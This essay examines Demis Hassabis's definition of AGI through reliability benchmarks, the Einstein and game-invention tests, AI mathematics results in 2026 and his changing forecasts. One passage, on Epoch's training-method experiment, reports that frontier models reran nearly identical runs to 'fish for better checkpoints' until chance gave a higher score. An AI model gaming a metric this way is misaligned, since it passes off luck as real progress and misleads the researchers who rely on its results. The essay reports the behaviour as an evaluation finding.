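The most direct test of reliability so far came from Hassabis's own laboratory on 24 November 2026. Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that are simple to explain, that people can answer without expertise, and that make a frontier model look absurd when it gets them wrong. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

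They began by collecting AI blunders that people had shared on social media, and used these to decide which basic abilities to test. They then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models available in May and June 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries. They expanded each of these "seed" questions into a family of four by changing the wording, objects or layout. The finished exam has 136 families, or 544 questions, of which 316 include an image. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 432 of the questions are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

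To get credit for a family, a model had to answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 right answers out of 16 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Models could not search the web or run code.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, they averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%.

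LeCun's arithmetic about compounding errors also applies to repeated tries. If a model is right on 97% of tries and the tries are independent, its chance of being right five times in a row is $0.97^5$, or about 86%. This is only an illustration. The exam's scoring rule requires 16 correct answers, and the match with the leaders' average is a coincidence.

Sixteen independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 61% of the time, so the leaders did far better than they would have if their errors were independent. Their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families, which they get wrong repeatedly, while they get most families right every time. The errors seem to come from a limited number of weak spots rather than general unreliability. The models can still sometimes solve problems in these weak spots, since the top five solved every family at least once when given four attempts.

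Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. Misjudging positions, directions or paths in an image made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects another 23%. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text, which makes sense if the errors start with how the models perceive the image.

The exam shows that newer models still fail repeatedly at some things that people find simple. But Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that models had gotten wrong, so models presumably fail more often on the exam than they would on easy questions picked at random.

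*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, provides separate evidence of the same weakness. Accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% across models, and was low even for models with good overall scores. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, eight models had all failed the same 62% of counting questions in all three runs. These repeated failures look like inability, whereas the leading models' visual failures on Google's exam reflect unreliability.

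### Would people pass?

No person is equally good at everything either, which is why Morris and colleagues compare models with groups of people. They also call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric" idea. A system counts as jagged only because its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. Hassabis can accept this, since he openly chose the human brain as his standard and gave a reason for it.

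Human unreliability is more awkward for Hassabis. The raters who checked the exam averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, which is lower than the leading models scored. The selection of questions should also have favoured the raters, because each seed question was one that a model had got wrong, and it was kept only if at least three of four raters got it right. If consistency means making no more mistakes than a person, the best models may already be consistent on these questions, at least when they answer once.

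The comparison is rough because a bored or hurried rater may do much worse than they could. It also doesn't show how people would do on the full test of 16 answers. If a rater's mistakes were independent, 90.8% accuracy per question would mean getting all 16 right only 21% of the time, but people's mistakes presumably cluster too. Without a human score under the same rule, it is unclear whether 92.4% is below the human standard. Hassabis's demand for consistency depends on that human score, and it can't require a perfect score if people would not get one.

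### Jagged AI at work

Morris and colleagues argue that highly jagged systems could transform society long before any system reaches a general human floor. For instance, a system that codes very well could speed up AI research even if it produced few original ideas. They also suggest that jagged AI may tend to complement workers, who keep the tasks it does badly. Smoother AI might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. They have not tested this hypothesis.

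None of this refutes Hassabis, because his definition concerns what AGI is, not when AI starts to matter. But "not yet AGI" offers little reassurance to people whose jobs consist of tasks that jagged AI does well.

Rojas notes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, it would fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps, unless the model or a person catches the mistakes. An employer may therefore care about consistency as much as Hassabis does, for reasons unrelated to the definition of AGI.

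### The school-maths example in late 2026

Hassabis's best-known example is now dated. Kelly and colleagues' list of AI's best achievements goes well beyond olympiad medals, to AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Only 12 of their 544 questions are basic arithmetic. Since each seed question had to be one that a mid-2026 model got wrong, this suggests that mistakes in simple sums had become hard to find, although the balance of questions may have other causes. His other example, counting, has held up better, at least for counting things in a picture.

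The change weakens the argument from expertise. Failing at school maths was a striking example because the medal was also for maths. Miscounting coffee mugs is a visual mistake. A mathematician with bad eyesight might make it too, and nobody would think less of their proofs. Visual mistakes still count against a system under Hassabis's definition, because seeing is one of the things the brain does. But they are evidence of poor vision, and much weaker evidence that the system's mathematical ability is superficial.

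The DeepMind Institute's directors expect AI's remaining gaps, including its lack of consistency, to close soon. Morris and colleagues wrote in January that the frontier "is, and will likely remain, jagged". Both forecasts could come true if developers brought every ability up to the human level while mathematics and coding moved even further ahead of the rest. The resulting AI would satisfy Hassabis's demand for consistency but have a higher jaggedness index than before.

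## Must AGI invent? His tests, the missing breakthroughs and his dates

Under Hassabis's definition, an AI that made no more mistakes than a person would still not be AGI if it could not produce important new ideas. In January 2025 he told Big Technology that he had always treated inventing scientific hypotheses as a benchmark for AGI, and that AI systems were a long way from doing it. The two main tests he has proposed are inventing a great game and rediscovering Einstein's physics.

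### A game as deep as Go

In March 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which several professionals took for a mistake. The move turned out to be excellent, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played it about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo's neural networks suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, while a search procedure looked ahead through the possible replies. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis described this as a general way to find something new, in which a model captures what people already know and a search explores beyond it.

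The search needs a goal, which in Go is to win the game. A request to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go has no such clear goal. Hassabis said the systems of 2025 would not be able to narrow that request down to something manageable, which is why he wants an AGI to invent a game and not just a move.

Software has already invented games that people enjoy. In the late 2000s Cameron Browne's program Ludi recombined the rules of existing board games and tested the results by playing them. One of the new games, Yavalath, went on sale. Players win by getting four in a row but lose if they get three first. Nobody claims it is as deep as Go, so the hard part of Hassabis's test is the standard he sets. Researchers could measure part of that depth by checking whether players keep improving for years, but people would have to judge elegance. Go's reputation has developed over more than two thousand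 years, and nobody knows whether one person invented the game. A new game might need decades of play before anyone could compare it with Go.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis also proposes training an AI only on knowledge from before a theory of relativity and seeing whether it derives the theory. He has used different cutoffs. In July 2025 he suggested giving a system everything written up to 1900 and asking for both special relativity (1905) and general relativity (1915). In February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit, he chose 1911 and general relativity alone. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system able to do this "would be AGI". InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), an account of an October profile in The Wall Street Journal, gives a 1901 cutoff with Einstein's 1905 papers as the target. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* covers the same profile but gives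 the 1911 version.

These are quite different tests. By 1901 physicists knew that an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz had proposed that moving objects shorten in the direction of travel and so hide the effect, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains. Joseph Larmor had even published equations equivalent to those of special relativity, including the one for time:

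$$t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $t$ and $x$ are the time and place of an event for one observer, $t'$ is its time for another observer moving at speed $v$, and $c$ is the speed of light. Zahavy (2026) writes in *LLMs can't jump* that earlier physicists such as Poincaré regarded $t'$ as a "fictitious time". Einstein's radical step was to treat it as time itself. An AI that only wrote down the equation would therefore fail the test. It would have to explain that moving clocks really do disagree, and preferably derive this from simple principles as Einstein did.

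A 1901 cutoff would make one of the 1905 papers harder for the AI than it was for Einstein. When he proposed that light comes in separate packets, he used measurements that Philipp Lenard had published in 1902.

The 1911 test has the opposite problem. Newton's theory of gravity had only one known anomaly, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, and most astronomers had blamed it on an undiscovered planet. Einstein was motivated by wanting a theory that covered accelerating observers, not by a mass of awkward data. In 1907 he realised that someone in free fall feels no gravity. By the end of 1911 he had published that idea and a prediction that gravity bends light. A model trained on those papers would start with his central insight and would have to find the equations, which took him four more years. That is still very hard, but a 1906 cutoff would be a better test of originality.

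### Models that know only the past

Several groups have trained language models on historical text, but they have little text to train on. The model card *GPT-1905* describes training on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers from before 1905. *History LLMs* describes a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens of text up to 1913. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, almost 400 times as many as GPT-1905. English text also leaves out most of the German papers that Einstein read.

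The text is also of poor quality. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a model on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. They found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from standard machine transcriptions of old pages as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would still be far behind the frontier, and the earlier cutoffs Hassabis wants would leave less text.

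It is also hard to keep later information out of a model trained on old text. Talkie was supposed to contain nothing from after 1930, but it had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Libraries misdate documents, editors add modern introductions to old books, and newer transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used two current Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which could pass on modern habits of thought.

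Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has made the most direct attempt at the Einstein test. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a summary of a report in Nature. He then gave it descriptions of puzzling results, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's packets of light. Usually it failed, producing plausible-sounding physics without any grasp of how the phenomena were connected.

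The pulses may not be even a partial success, because a judge who already knows the answer can read too much into a vague phrase. Hla also gave the model the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity. This was a large hint, because choosing the right puzzle was part of Einstein's achievement. According to Hla's model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, his standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, although he also trained a stricter version.

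The failures reveal little about frontier models. The stricter model has 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and nobody would expect a model of that size to derive relativity, even with modern training data. The Einstein test clearly illustrates what Hassabis means by invention, but nobody can yet run it at a scale where failure would be informative.

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks that size is not the main obstacle. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning:

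- Deduction applies a known rule to a case and works out the result.
- Induction infers a rule from many cases.
- Abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result.

Zahavy argues that nobody could have deduced general relativity's starting assumptions, and that there was too little data to reach them by induction. Einstein therefore had to use abduction, which he did by imagining physical situations such as falling. Zahavy concludes that LLMs are "structurally incapable" of this jump and need models of the physical world.

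His history is persuasive, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion about LLMs. Einstein's use of physical imagination doesn't show that nothing else would work. LLMs can propose explanations, but it's unclear whether they can find a deep one and recognise its value. An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues is more direct evidence of a weakness. According to 张, they trained a model on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. That model was specialised, though, and a general one that can write and test its own equations might do better.

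### Almost no human would pass

Hassabis's definition of AGI covers the whole range of human ability, so it includes what Einstein's brain did. Almost everyone alive, including most physicists, would fail the Einstein test despite being generally intelligent. That would be a decisive objection to the test if AGI meant the ability of a typical person.

The reply justifies including invention in the definition, but it also affects how to interpret a failed test. There were perhaps a thousand academic physicists in 1900, with much the same brain architecture as Einstein, and they did not find special relativity. If an AI had the same one-in-a-thousand chance on each independent attempt, ten attempts would all fail 99% of the time, and researchers would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. Someone would then have to pick the right theory out of the 3,000 without using knowledge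 of the answer. If the AI couldn't do this, the judges would be supplying part of the discovery.

Hassabis told Fridman that a system should manage several such feats in different domains, that world experts should check them, and that the system should be able to explain its ideas. Passing the Einstein test once might not show the breadth that his definition requires.

### The mathematics of 2026

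Hassabis said in July 2025 that coming up with a really good conjecture is harder than solving one. He thought AI might eventually solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. He was much less sure that it could pose a question that Terence Tao would consider deep. AI's impressive mathematical results in 2026 settle questions that people had already asked.

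In May 2026, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grew only slightly faster than $n$, as $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. To disprove this, the model had to show that some arrangements of ever more points have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for a fixed $\delta$ greater than zero. 张 reports that Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and did not rely on brute force. But Mullainathan added that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, without a leap like Einstein's.

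The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about formulas that move every point in a space to another point. The formulas are polynomials, built only from additions and multiplications. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can always undo the move. By July 2026 someone using Anthropic's Claude Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao noted that it was very quick to check but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Of the three results, this is the most like Move 37, because it is a surprising answer in a vast space, with a clear test of whether it works.

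In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis had gone unproved since 1859, and solving it is strong evidence that AI can contribute to the deepest mathematics. How strongly it suggests that AI can invent depends on where the proof's main ideas came from, which the existence of a proof doesn't establish.

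Hassabis didn't change his standard in response to these results, since he had already distinguished between solving and posing problems. But the distinction isn't always clear. Special relativity also answered an existing question, which was why nobody could detect the ether. Einstein gave a new kind of answer, and a mathematical proof can do that too. General relativity fits Hassabis's distinction better, because Einstein largely set the problem himself. Good questions may also take longer to recognise than good answers. Mathematicians can check a counterexample in minutes but may need years to discover that a conjecture is fruitful.

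### Inventing a training method

Hassabis also suggested testing whether an AI could have come up with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that resembles a small, modern version of this test. The experiment avoids the shortage of old text by using a discovery so recent that two frontier models had not seen it.

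The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared methods over similar amounts of time. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Epoch put Fable 5's figure at 2%, and Owen and Bye say its technique failed to improve performance.

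Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described these runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Having the idea was only part of the difficulty, since newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got closest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up.

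This is better evidence against AI inventiveness than the historical models, because the systems were near the frontier. But it is only one task, and the comparison favours people because Epoch chose a human method that had worked and left out the many human projects that led nowhere. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same task and computing time. The company Prime Intellect did find something similar in a separate experiment with several research agents, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of its runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best ones used ingredients like those in published work.

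The contrast with mathematics may arise because progress there is easier to check. A proof checker can show whether each step is valid, whereas a small gain in a training run may be luck. Neither experiment tested whether an AI could choose an important problem, since people set the goal in both.

### What he thinks is missing

Hassabis has named several abilities that current systems lack, and most would help with invention. One is continual learning, the ability to learn from new experience after training ends. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed, so information from one conversation is lost unless something stores it. Retraining the model on new material can damage earlier learning, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

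Memory is a closely related gap. A model can process a lot of text at once, but 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a write-up of an interview with Hassabis, describes this as not enough for long-term intelligence. Agents would also need to consolidate what they learn into lasting knowledge, as brains do with recent experiences, and to avoid forgetting it. Long-term planning is another gap. Einstein worked on general relativity for years, with many false starts, and a system that loses track of its aims after a few days could not do that.

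The remaining item on his list is a world model. He used to think that an AI might have to act in the world, perhaps through a robot, to understand everyday physics. He told Fridman that Google's video generator Veo had surprised him by learning a good deal about liquids and materials from videos alone. That makes the gap look smaller, but predicting how a liquid will move falls far short of the new physical axioms Zahavy demands.

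Hassabis has estimated that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs. In July 2025 he saw about a 50% chance that it would need new ideas rather than only scaled-up versions of existing methods. Google DeepMind was dividing its resources roughly equally between scaling and developing new ideas. Either way, he expects large foundation models to be part of AGI, so he is looking for ways to add to them rather than replace them.

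### His forecasts

At a Wall Street Journal event in May 2023, Hassabis said AGI might be just a few years away, perhaps within a decade. His later forecasts are easier to compare as calendar years. His April and June 2026 forecasts come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and his May forecast comes from Mentat's *The Einstein test*. Kanchwala mentions longer forecasts Hassabis made at Davos and in India, without giving the figures.

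| Date | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, perhaps within a decade | By 2033 |
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| April 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| July 2025 | 50% chance by 2030 | 2030 as the even-odds date |
| January and February 2026 (Davos and India) | Longer than three to five years | Beyond 2031 at the far end |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
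| May 2026 | Around 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029–2031, or 2028–2032 with the margin |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

"I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said in October 2026. His forecasts did move nearer during 2026, but over a longer period they have moved back and forth. In January 2025, the midpoint of his range was January 2029. Three months later it was late 2032. It had moved back to mid-2030 by June 2026 and to spring 2029 by October, slightly later than where it began. His "three to five years" has become "two to three" largely because almost two years have passed.

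Some of the movement in Hassabis's dates may come from loose speech. A 50% chance by 2030 and a range of years are different kinds of estimate, and he could honestly give either on different days. But in about three months his range went from three to five years up to five to ten years, which is too large a change to be rounding.

A more serious charge is that he can't expect AGI so soon if it still needs breakthroughs that nobody has made. As a rough test, suppose breakthroughs of the right kind arrive at random, once every three years on average. The chance of at least one within two and a half years is $1 - e^{-2.5/3}$, or about 57%, and the chance of at least two is about 20%. If there is a 50% chance that AGI needs none, a 25% chance that it needs one and a 25% chance that it needs two, the chance of having enough by then is about 69%.

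On those assumptions his dates are consistent with his doubts, but only because there may be no need for a breakthrough. If at least one is certainly needed, the chance falls to about 38%, before allowing any time to turn an idea into a finished system. Three years passed, for example, between the transformer paper and GPT-3. The charge is therefore strongest if Hassabis now believes that continual learning or invention definitely requires a new idea. He can call an ability missing without believing that, because more training or better engineering might supply it.

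Hassabis's October forecast is also hard to reconcile with Legg's. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, Legg's forecast would put full AGI at about 2031 to 2034. Hassabis's definition is close to full AGI, yet his range ends in 2029. Either he is considerably more optimistic than his co-founder, or he is forecasting a system that would not quite meet his own definition.
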